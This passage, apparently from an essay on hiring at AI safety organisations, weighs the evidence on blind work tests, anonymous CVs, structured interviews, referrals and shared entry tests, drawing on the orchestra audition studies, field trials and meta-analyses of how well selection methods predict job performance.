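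Anonymity also kept graders from making allowances for candidates who had worse working conditions. The charity timed its work test, and a commenter pointed out that a time limit favours people with a second monitor, a fast connection and a quiet room.

### What organisations do now

Coefficient Giving still marks most of its work tests blind, although some later tests may take place in person. It says its interviews complement the tests rather than replace them. Staff read every application at the first screen, but it doesn't say that it hides names at that stage. Epoch AI and Arcadia's research group have also marked their work tests blind. Successif, which advises professionals moving into work on AI risk, used blind tests to choose its advisers and liked the results, but didn't use blind tests for a recent operations job.

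MATS and GovAI describe their selection stages without mentioning whether graders see names. MATS asks applicants to name two referees at the start but contacts them only later. According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, applicants submit a written application and may then take an automated reasoning test of about 20 minutes. Those who advance take a paid work test, then have an interview and reference checks. A computer-marked reasoning score doesn't depend on the candidate's name, so it is blind even if the rest of the application isn't. But a language model that scores CVs, as at MATS, could give higher scores to applicants from a famous university unless somebody removed the university's name first.

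### The orchestra study and its critics

The best-known evidence for blind review comes from orchestras that had musicians audition behind a screen. Goldin and Rouse (2000), in *Orchestrating Impartiality*, collected records from eight major orchestras, dating from the late 1950s to 1995. The records covered 7,065 musicians and let Goldin and Rouse compare how the same person did in auditions with and without a screen.

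In a 1997 version of the paper, Goldin and Rouse reported that the screen raised a woman's chance of getting through certain preliminary rounds by 50% and made her several times as likely to win the final round. They estimated that blind auditions explained 30% to 55% of the increase in women's share of new hires.

Following individuals matters because a screen may change who auditions. Suppose ten experienced women audition without a screen, and each has a 20% chance of advancing. With a screen, their chance rises to 30%, but 20 less experienced women also audition, each with a 10% chance. On average, five of the 30 women advance, so women's overall success rate falls from 20% to about 17% even though the screen improved the chances of each of the original ten.

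This method can estimate the effect only from musicians who auditioned under both systems, so some comparisons have few cases. Goldin and Rouse acknowledged in their abstract that some estimates had large standard errors and that one effect consistently went in the opposite direction. People who repeated the 50% figure rarely mentioned these caveats.

In *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination* (2019), the data scientist Jonatan Pallesen reanalysed the study's published tables. He concluded that the study offered no statistically significant evidence that screens helped women (quoted in Hot Air, 2019). He thought the unadjusted results weakly suggested that screens helped men, a pattern that an influx of less experienced women could produce. The statistician Andrew Gelman called the data "too noisy to form any strong conclusions" (quoted in The College Fix, *New research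 pokes holes in famous study on gender bias*).

Gelman also couldn't work out how Goldin and Rouse had calculated the 50%. The Jakarta Post's *Can blind auditions help women succeed?* (2019) reports Goldin's reply that the figure came from isolating cases involving the same people. The article adds that noisy data don't prove that the screen had no effect. That seems right, but the noise is also a reason not to quote 50% as the established size of the effect. *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality* (Fang and O'Flaherty, 2020) found that blind auditions also led orchestras to hire more Asian musicians.

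### When hiding names hurts the people it should help

In a French trial, anonymous CVs made firms less likely to interview and hire candidates from minorities, the opposite of what supporters of anonymous CVs expected. The public employment service invited firms with vacancies to take part, then randomly gave those that volunteered either anonymous or ordinary CVs (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015).

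The employers who volunteered may have been unusually well disposed towards minority candidates, since prejudiced employers had little reason to join. Employers who can see a candidate's background can also make allowances for it, for example by attributing a gap in employment to discrimination rather than laziness. When the name is hidden, they still see the gap but can't make that allowance. Boring, Coffman and colleagues (2026), in *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply*, cite the French trial as evidence that under-represented candidates can gain by revealing who they are when employers want to hire more people like them.

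An Australian government trial in 2017 found something similar when it gave more than 2,000 public-service managers randomly assigned CVs to choose from, some of which hid the candidate's sex. Managers were less likely to shortlist women when sex was hidden. Independent Women's *Another look at blind auditions and sexism in orchestra hiring* (2019), a campaign group's account, attributes this to many senior managers already favouring women slightly to make up for past discrimination. The trial was an exercise, not real hiring, so managers may have been more careful to appear fair than they are at work.

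The most relevant study for AI safety is Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), which tested the effect of famous names and institutions at a computer science conference. Two reviewers of each paper could see who had written it and two couldn't. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by about 1.6 for famous authors and for top universities, and by about 2.1 for top companies. If a blind reviewer had a 50% chance of recommending a paper from a top company, a reviewer who could see where it came from would have about a 68% chance.

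The reviewers were experts judging technical work, much like a research team reading a candidate's proposal. But the experiment couldn't show which group judged the papers better. A famous author's record may be a good reason to trust a result that a reviewer can't check, or the reviewer may just be impressed by the name.

### Why the results differ

Hiding a name prevents graders from responding to it with prejudice, favouritism or a justified allowance. The effect on a group therefore depends on how graders treated that group when they could see names.

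| What graders did when they could see who it was | Who loses when they can't |
|---|---|
| Favoured famous authors and top institutions (computer science conference) | Famous authors and top institutions |
| Favoured women slightly (Australian managers) | Women |
| Made allowances for minority candidates (a likely explanation of the French result) | Minority candidates |
| Marked women down slightly (recruiters in the experiment by Boring and colleagues) | Men |

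Staff at an AI safety organisation might trust a former colleague's application more than a stranger's and also want to hire from countries where the organisation has nobody. Blind marking would stop both preferences from affecting the marks. An employer that wants to keep the preference for new countries can act on it before the test, as Coefficient Giving does by recruiting at conferences abroad, or after it, as Giving What We Can did.

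Blind marking also doesn't help find people who never applied. If 90 of 100 applicants are insiders and the other 10 are equally able, a fair test will on average pass nine insiders for every outsider. Open Philanthropy used blind marking in its 2018 hiring round, and the top group still came overwhelmingly from its own networks.

Giving What We Can put a lot of work into outreach. A director had attended conferences in India and Latin America before the job opened, and staff used a directory of professionals to contact people outside their own networks. Roughly half of the 145 applicants lived in non-English-speaking countries, and most of those lived outside Europe. Most candidates at the work test and work trial were women. Because there was only one round and no comparison, nobody can tell how much the outreach and the blind marking each contributed to these results.

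### Whether blind review changes who applies

If outsiders expect unfair treatment, a promise of blind review might persuade more of them to apply. Boring and colleagues tested this in 2024 with an online experiment in the United States. The final sample had 2,488 people playing job candidates and 1,217 playing recruiters. Candidates took a ten-question coding test, then chose between a sure payment and applying for a "job", which paid $1 if a recruiter would hire them. They made the choice twice, once with a CV that showed their sex and age and once with one that hid both. Recruiters earned more if they hired people who had done well on the test.

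Women were less willing to apply than men with similar CVs, but hiding applicants' sex and age shrank the gap by about a quarter. Hiding these details appealed most to people with high test scores. Recruiters who could see a candidate's sex were about two percentage points less likely to hire a woman than a man with the same CV.

The researchers then told every candidate, truthfully, that a particular recruiter had turned them down. Willingness to apply again fell nearly 40% more among people rejected on a blind CV than among people rejected on an ordinary one. Among women, the drop was twice as large. A woman rejected on an ordinary CV could blame prejudice, but a blind rejection seemed to reflect more on her ability. Women rejected on a blind CV lowered their estimate of their chance of being hired by 11 percentage points, compared with six for young men.

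Overall, the people hired under blind review were no less skilled, and women and older people were at least as well represented among them. But the stakes were tiny, and the effect on applications showed up only when the researchers compared the same person's two choices. Someone asked to choose twice, once with their sex on the CV and once without, may pay more attention to the difference than a real applicant would.

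Real jobseekers seem to care about hiding their names. Boring and colleagues also examined about 1.3 million applications through a French public employment service in 2014–15, which let people choose whether employers saw their name at first. Only about 20% agreed to reveal it, perhaps partly because the service hid names by default.

An outsider to AI safety who fails in a round known to favour insiders can blame the process. After a blind round, the same person may decide they aren't good enough and leave the field, even if the only evidence was one noisy two-hour test. Employers can reduce this risk by telling people how close they came. Giving What We Can sent scores to rejected applicants who had asked for feedback and scored above a certain mark, and at the work test stage it added reviewers' comments and examples of strong answers.

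### A grader who likes blind tests but doubts they raise diversity

One person who replied to the applicant in Rome had marked anonymous tests for an employer that wanted to find overlooked international candidates. This person had also been through many partly blind processes, inside and outside effective altruism, and got their job after two blind stages and a final in-person stage. They thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks but weren't very confident.

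They worried most about rejecting exceptional people who were bad at the skill being tested. The processes they trusted were all very carefully designed and had at least two blind stages, a quick filter followed by a much longer task. They also doubted that blind hiring still makes a workforce more diverse, and thought it might make it slightly less diverse. They were most confident about this for women in software engineering, where many employers now try to hire more women. They were less sure about nationality, but guessed that blind tests could backfire at non-profits trying to build international teams.

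This is one person's experience, but it fits the Australian and French results. It is also compatible with the employer's original aim, since a blind test could reveal a brilliant candidate in Lagos whom a CV reader would have missed, even if the overall share of foreign hires fell.

The grader thought blind tests suited technical jobs best, because an organisation can benefit from a brilliant engineer while limiting the damage if that person is very difficult to work with. In operations, a bad hire can do more harm and an outstanding one adds less. However, an employer can mark the first test blind and still check references before making an offer, so this is mainly an argument against keeping the whole process blind.

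### Why anonymity is hard to keep in a small field

Much of the best evidence about a researcher also identifies them. MATS advises applicants to publish blog posts and share their research, both to build a record and to "cultivate strong references". An employer that removed papers, code and past supervisors from an application would discard the evidence that managers in the field say they value most. The applicant in Rome avoids this problem by hiding the record only until someone has marked the first task.

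A candidate's answer to a hiring task can reveal who they are even when their name is hidden. If they propose an experiment that only half a dozen people have been discussing, a grader who works on the same subject may guess who wrote it. Graders from another team would recognise fewer candidates but might also judge the proposal less well. Setting everyone the same unfamiliar problem helps, although the answers will still show how fluent each candidate is in the field's ideas.

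Anonymity ends once reviewers see references. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that mentors see what referees wrote while reviewing applicants. A familiar name can therefore influence the final ranking. Suppose a connected candidate is three times as likely as an equally able stranger to pass the first screen, and 1.5 times as likely to succeed after that, which makes them 4.5 times as likely to succeed overall. A blind first screen would remove only the first advantage, leaving them 1.5 times as likely to succeed.

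AI-written answers are another problem for anonymous grading, because the grader has only the text to go on. Coefficient Giving says that language models have made writing skill harder to assess. It is designing tests that depend on judgement in complicated situations, and is trying out video and other formats. If candidates have to appear on video, they will no longer be anonymous. Successif's recruiter has also become less keen on written tests, and now prefers to ask people about their past work in an interview. The recent operations job went to someone with several years' relevant experience and no involvement in effective altruism, so an employer can hire an outsider without a blind test if it looks for experience.

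MATS warns that it monitors applications for the use of language models and may disqualify people who used them. It reports that in the summer 2026 round, its detection program flagged about half of the answers to technical governance questions as AI-generated, but only 7% to 12% of writing samples. The people who supplied samples may have differed in other ways from those who answered the governance questions. But if samples are more likely to be the applicant's own work, employers have a reason to ask for them. Published samples are easy to trace, though, so asking for them makes it harder to hide applicants' identities.

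### The cost of marking everyone's work

Reading anonymous work takes much longer than glancing at a CV. Coefficient Giving says marking a full round of tests might take a week. GiveWell, the charity evaluator, distrusts hiring based mainly on interviews and says it spends "a huge amount of staff effort" developing and grading its work trials.

GovAI's fellowships attract nearly 20,000 applications a year for around 100 places, according to its *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*. Reading one short anonymous task from every applicant would take about 1,700 hours at five minutes each, or roughly 42 full-time weeks. An automated test avoids most of that work, but it can only assess what a computer can mark.

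The applicant in Rome estimated that blind screening would add three hours to a round of 100 applications, at a cost of $300. They also estimated a 1% chance per round of finding someone worth $200,000 more than the usual hire, for an expected gain of $2,000. Under more pessimistic assumptions, the expected gain was $500.

Three hours for 100 applications allows less than two minutes each. The grader who had looked for international candidates needed at least five minutes per test, and usually more, to feel even fairly confident. At five minutes each, the cost rises to about $830, which is still worth paying on the main estimate but not on the pessimistic one.

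Neither figure includes the candidates' time. Another person who replied said that application forms usually take less than 20 minutes, while the shortest work test they had seen took an hour. If half of 100 applicants fail at the first stage, those 50 people would spend 50 hours on tests instead of about 17 on forms. Paying all 100 applicants $20 for the hour would cost another $2,000 and use up the whole expected gain. Employers could instead give everyone a 10- or 15-minute task and save the paid test for those who do well, though short tasks are less informative.

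The applicant also suggested that an employer experiment by screening half of its applications as usual and half blind, then comparing the finalists. A small non-profit with three finalists from each half would learn almost nothing from one round. GovAI receives enough applications to learn much more, particularly if it also compared how the two groups of fellows performed.

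## What structured assessment changes

Blind marking ends at the interview. Structured assessment can still limit favouritism after that, because the employer sets the questions and scoring rules in advance and judges every candidate on the same job-related criteria.

### How an employer builds it

The employer starts with a job analysis, which means working out what the new person will do. A team hiring an engineer to test AI models might list designing experiments, writing code that colleagues can rely on, and explaining results. The team then turns the list into a few criteria, perhaps four, because with a dozen, interviewers would collect very little evidence on each.

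Every candidate gets the same question or task for each criterion. To assess experimental design, an interviewer could describe a study in which a model seemed to become more honest after extra training, and ask what else might explain the result. The interviewer can then ask how the candidate would check.

Staff also write down what earns each score, which psychologists call anchoring the scale. A candidate who accepts the study's conclusion gets 1. One who spots the missing comparison after a hint gets 3, and one who spots it unprompted and suggests a simple way to test it gets 5. Without anchors, an interviewer can easily give someone they like the benefit of the doubt.

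Interviewers record their scores before hearing anyone else's, because if the most senior person says first that a former colleague did brilliantly, the others may adjust theirs. The interviewers can discuss large disagreements afterwards and note the reason for any change.

Many interviews that researchers call structured leave some of this out. In *The Structured Employment Interview*, Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues (2014) checked 104 interviews described in articles from 1997 to 2010 against a list of 15 features of structure. The average interview had about six. Roughly three-quarters used the same questions for everyone and two-thirds used anchored scales, but only 4% barred interviewers from discussing candidates between interviews. The true figures may be higher, since articles don't always describe everything the interviewers did.

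Levashina and colleagues also worry about small talk, because interviewers may form an impression before the first set question. In AI safety, small talk can easily turn to mutual friends. A colleague who isn't scoring the candidate could greet them instead.

### A referred candidate and a stranger

Suppose two people apply for the engineering job. A member of staff has referred one of them, and nobody at the organisation knows the other. The referral guarantees that someone will read the whole application carefully, which is an advantage when most applications get less than five minutes, but it adds nothing to the candidate's score. The stranger passes the ordinary screen, and two interviewers score both candidates from 1 to 5. The table shows the average scores.

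| Criterion | Weight | Referred candidate | Unknown candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs sound experiments | 40% | 3 | 4 |
| Writes reliable code | 30% | 4 | 4 |
| Explains results clearly | 20% | 4 | 4 |
| Takes risks from AI seriously | 10% | 4 | 3 |
| Referral | 0% | Full reading, no points | None |
| Weighted total | | 3.6 | 3.9 |

The unknown candidate wins. A half-point bonus for the referral would have reversed the result, even though the referred candidate did worse on the most important part of the job.

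The employer can still use what a referrer knows about a candidate. If the referrer once supervised the candidate, the employer can ask near the end of the process how the candidate reacted when an experiment failed, and count the answer as evidence about experimental design. It should ask the same question of a former manager of any candidate who wasn't referred. A referrer who has only met the candidate at a conference won't be able to answer, so the candidate's score won't change.

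Giving no points for the referral itself discards some information. But in Pallais and Sands's simulation, an employer that already had CVs gained very little from also knowing who had been referred, and it hired almost no one without a referral.

Choosing the weights also takes judgement. Hutchinson, who made the fullest case for asking around about candidates, finds that scoring helps an interviewer be explicit about which traits matter and what evidence there is for them. But Hutchinson doubts that any formula captures everything an employer wants, and uses the totals as a guide. An employer could let staff overrule the total if they write down a reason based on one of the criteria, and not on how long they have known the candidate.

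### How well interviews and work tests predict performance

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of research on 19 hiring methods. It estimated each method's validity, the correlation between candidates' hiring scores and their later job performance. Other researchers have cited the paper more than 6,500 times. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the 1998 figures with the lower ones Sackett and colleagues had published a year earlier.

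| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Range covering about 80% of settings (2022) | Chance that the higher scorer of two applicants is the better worker (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 | 64% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 to 0.21 | 52% |

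The last column assumes that scores and performance follow a bell curve. A figure of 50% in that column would be no better than a coin toss. "Work sample" here means roughly the same as "work test".

Some of the changes come from newer data, but the main dispute is about range restriction, which makes a method look less accurate among people an employer has already selected. Studies that test applicants and later measure how well those hired perform can show how much hiring narrowed the range of scores, and researchers used figures from these studies to correct all the others too. But about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, who had almost never been hired through the test in question. Sackett and colleagues argue that hiring had probably narrowed the range of these employees' scores only slightly, so the usual correction inflated the results.

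Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, reply that making no correction is also a mistake. Current staff may never have taken a particular reasoning test, but their employer probably chose them for qualities related to it. They cite evidence that scores among employees are only about 70% as spread out as among applicants on cognitive tests, and about 90% on personality tests. They also cite reviews from 1980 and 1984 that found similar validities in studies of applicants and of current staff. They would estimate the applicants' range from national applicant data, reduced somewhat because the applicants for any one job are more alike.

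Sackett and colleagues accept that range restriction can matter in studies of current staff. In their simulations, it mattered when the original hiring method correlated above 0.7 with the new test and the employer had hired at most 10% of applicants. They consider that combination implausible for the average study. Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, welcomes the lower figures but calls it "a dubious practice" to use corrected validities in selection at all.

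The true figures for structured interviews and work samples may therefore be higher than the 2022 estimates. Both methods beat unstructured interviews on either set of estimates, and years of experience come last. A cautious employer might look at the bottom of each range, where work samples do slightly better than structured interviews. A small non-profit that would struggle to recover from a bad hire has good reason to use both.

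The figure for experience means that how long a candidate has worked is a poor guide to how good they are, so an employer learns more by asking what they did in those years. It doesn't mean that someone who has never written code would do as well as someone who has.

These averages come from many kinds of work, and nobody appears to have measured how well hiring methods predict performance at AI safety organisations. Such studies often measure performance by a manager's rating. If the manager favours people like themselves both in the interview and in the rating a year later, the interview will look more accurate than it is.

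### What a better signal does for strangers

Better assessment helps strangers most. In the earlier example, the bar was an expected ability one standard deviation above average. The employer's scores for strangers had a correlation of only 0.35 with ability, so 0.2% of strangers reached the bar.

If a structured interview and a work test raise the correlation for strangers to 0.5, the share of strangers who pass rises to 2.3%. Known candidates pass at a rate of 7.7%, which is about three times the rate for strangers, down from 36 times.

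If staff know 20 of the 670 applicants for the special-projects post, the expected number of strangers who clear the bar rises from 1.4 to about 15. An employer that considers only its contacts would miss roughly nine in ten of the applicants who clear the bar, instead of about half.

A correlation of 0.5 is ambitious but possible. If a structured interview has a validity of 0.42, a work test has a validity of 0.33, and the two scores correlate at 0.3 (an illustrative figure), the best combination has a validity of about 0.47. Nobody can interview 650 strangers, which is the bigger difficulty. The employer would gain the full benefit only if its first screen also improved, for example by asking every applicant one or two short job-related questions and scoring the answers against anchors.

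### The dispute over unstructured interviews

Hutchinson deliberately runs some unstructured interviews. Set questions make interviews equally difficult and force the employer to decide what it wants to learn, but they also stop an interviewer from pursuing an unexpected strength or weakness. Hutchinson compares unstructured interviews to university admissions interviews in philosophy, where the interviewer probes a candidate's argument in depth to see how well they reason. An employer may also have different doubts about different candidates. If the work tests leave it unsure whether one finalist can manage staff and whether another can write, asking both the same questions would waste half of each interview.

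The recruiter who now turns down most back-channel requests agreed with much of this but thought Hutchinson had defined structure too narrowly. The recruiter prefers semi-structured interviews, in which everyone gets roughly the same questions and the interviewer follows up until they have plenty of evidence on each. The aim is to compare candidates on particular skills without requiring their answers to follow the same script. Research practice seems to support this broader definition, since researchers routinely call an interview structured when the interviewer can probe freely. Only 27% of the interviews that Levashina and colleagues examined limited follow-up questions.

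Much of the disagreement then disappears. Hutchinson describes a two-hour test for prospective advisers at 80,000 Hours, most of which is a call with a staff member about people the candidate might advise. Hutchinson also once assessed a therapist for a grant by talking through how the therapist would handle a few typical problems. Another employer might call either one an interview, and it would be a structured interview if the interviewer discussed the same cases with every candidate and scored the same skills.

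Some research supports unstructured interviews. *Rethinking the Validity of Interviews for Employment Decision Making* (Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt, 2013) reanalysed data from *The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994), a review covering more than 86,000 people.

| Treatment of the data | Structured | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 0.27 | 0.19 |
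| Adjusted for unpublished studies only | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Corrected for errors in performance ratings and for range restriction | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| All of these | 0.45 | 0.56 |

The corrections in the third row roughly double the figure for structured interviews and triple it for unstructured ones. The correction is larger for unstructured interviews because two people who interview the same candidate without a structure agree less, and the method assumes that this extra noise hides more of the interview's real validity. It also assumes that hiring narrowed the range of scores by about a third for both types. Sackett and colleagues object to applying corrections of this size to studies of current staff.

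Their objection doesn't affect the second row, which is harder for supporters of structured interviews to dismiss. If researchers left disappointing studies of structured interviews unpublished, most of the unadjusted advantage may not be real. But the adjustment relies on a guess about which studies are missing. When managers had rated staff purely for research, structured interviews still scored higher after the adjustment, at 0.27 to 0.22, although there were only nine results for unstructured ones.

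An employer can also make unstructured interviews more accurate by averaging the scores from several. A 2004 analysis that Oh and colleagues cite in their 2013 chapter estimated that three or four would be as accurate as one structured interview. An AI company may hold that many anyway, but a non-profit with eight staff would struggle to.

Structured assessment also has drawbacks. Huffcutt and Murphy, in *Structured interviews*, point out that charming speakers can outshine better workers even when the interviewer has a careful scoring scale. Their example is a tax accountant who knows the subject thoroughly but seems distant. They also think questions about past experience may overload people's memories, since a candidate has only seconds to find an example, compare it with others, recall the details and turn them into a story. This is probably even harder in a second language. An interviewer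 can help by leading the candidate through the memory in small steps, as lawyers do with witnesses. Huffcutt and Murphy also cite evidence that some types of structured interview work less well for complex jobs, and most AI safety research jobs are complex.

A reasonable interview for a senior researcher might therefore spend 40 minutes on problems that every candidate gets and 20 on doubts about that candidate, with the interviewer scoring both parts on the same criteria. But in a small field, a candidate may hear about the problems from a friend who had the same interview last month, so the employer should change them often or send them to everyone in advance.

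### An application form that looked nepotistic

Most questions on the form for a content job at the Centre for Effective Altruism were optional with or without a referral, according to someone who tried it. But applicants who reported a referral from someone involved in effective altruism saw a message saying the rest of the form was optional because of their referral. This led an EA Forum user to complain that a referral let applicants skip most of the questions, which the user called "overtly nepotistic".

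Other users were already defending the supposed shortcut. One suggested that the answers would add nothing to the first screen if a trusted colleague had recommended the candidate. Another had been referred for the job after reaching the final stage of a different hiring round. They expected several work trials and interviews to follow, so they thought a referral would make little difference to the outcome. They also thought most referrals were weak, often meaning only that the referrer had chatted with someone and gave them a 5–10% chance of getting the job.

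A forecast like that would be useful if it were accurate. In a round with 800 applicants for one job, the average applicant's chance is 0.125%, so a 5% chance is 40 times as high. But it's hard to tell a 5% chance from a 0.125% chance in a quick chat. Passing the first screen is also a large advantage when more than 90% of applicants fail it.

Optional questions can hurt referred applicants too. Someone who relies on a friend's name and leaves the rest blank may be rejected if the hiring manager has never heard of the friend. The employer can avoid both problems by requiring everyone to give short answers to the same questions, and by asking referrers how they know the applicant and what work they have seen.

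### Standard evaluations from mentors

The hiring managers and research leads MATS Research interviewed suggested that fellows could leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor. It would cover research taste, speed of execution, communication, independence and other qualities that matter to employers. A fellow who knew nobody beforehand would have detailed evidence from someone employers trust, without needing that person to lobby for them.

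Employers would still have to work out how generously each mentor rates. If one mentor's fellows average 4.5 out of 5 for independence and another's average 3, a 4 is below average from the first mentor and well above average from the second. But MATS has nearly as many mentors as fellows, so most mentors would rate only one or two fellows, and employers could take years to learn their habits. Anchored descriptions would help sooner. For example, a mentor could report whether the fellow chose the next experiment alone, chose it after discussion or waited for instructions. A second researcher could also grade the final report without knowing who wrote it.

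Mentors may overpraise fellows because they like them or because placements make the programme look good. An unfairly harsh evaluation, on the other hand, could follow a fellow to every employer. Fellows should be able to read their evaluation and add a reply, even if this makes mentors somewhat less candid. Standard evaluations don't help people who never get a fellowship, so employers should send the same questions to other applicants' former managers.

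### One entry test for several employers

One interviewee proposed the Presidential Management Fellowship, a former US government scheme, as a model. The interviewee said it was based on trust that people's earlier education or work had already made them capable, and that they only needed a way in. AI safety organisations that shared a test could agree to read every passing candidate's application in full, as they might for a referred candidate.

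Sharing a test between employers could save applicants a lot of time. If 500 people each apply to six employers and spend four hours on each application, they spend 12,000 hours in total. With a shared four-hour test followed by a one-hour task for each employer, they would spend 5,000.

The evidence suggests that the test should set a minimum score rather than rank people. Sackett and colleagues found that methods designed for a particular job usually predict performance better than general ones. They estimated the validity of general mental ability tests at 0.31, and cite a review of studies from this century that put it at 0.23. Ability tests can also exclude people. In the American data they compiled, the gap between the average scores of white and black candidates was 0.79 standard deviations on ability tests, 0.67 on work samples and 0.23 in structured interviews. Dropping the ability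 test from a combination of six methods lowered the combination's validity only from 0.61 to 0.56.

With a shared test, though, an able person who had a bad day could lose six chances at once. Employers could reduce this risk by letting people retake the test. They could also treat a pass as one way to get an application read in full, and still consider people who failed the test or never took it.

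### Letting a few rejected applicants through

An employer could also use the random check suggested in the comments on Hutchinson's post to estimate roughly how many good candidates its first screen misses. Suppose 800 people apply and 80 pass the screen. The employer randomly picks 24 of the 720 it rejected, gives all 104 people the same work test, and marks it blind.

If 20 of the 80 applicants who passed the screen meet the standard, and so do two of the 24 sampled from those rejected, the screen works to some extent, because applicants who passed are three times as likely to meet the standard. But two in 24 suggests that about 60 of the 720 rejected applicants would also have met it, compared with 20 of those who passed.

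With such a small sample, the true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from seven to about 195. Five similar rounds with the same success rate would narrow the range to roughly 30 to 110 per round. Small organisations could reach that precision sooner by pooling their results, provided they used similar screens and tests.

The employer should pay for the test, mention the practice in the advert and give the extra candidates a real chance of the job. It should also choose them from everyone it rejected. Testing only people who had narrowly failed the screen would probably turn up more good candidates, but it couldn't show what the screen had missed among those it ranked lower.

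The same 24 randomly chosen rejects can also serve as a comparison group for judging referrals. Staff would first screen every application without knowing who had a referral, then give the work test to the referred applicants who failed the screen. If these applicants do no better on the test than the random rejects, the referrals carry no useful information about the skills the test measures. If they do much better, the employer has good reason to keep reading referred applications in full.
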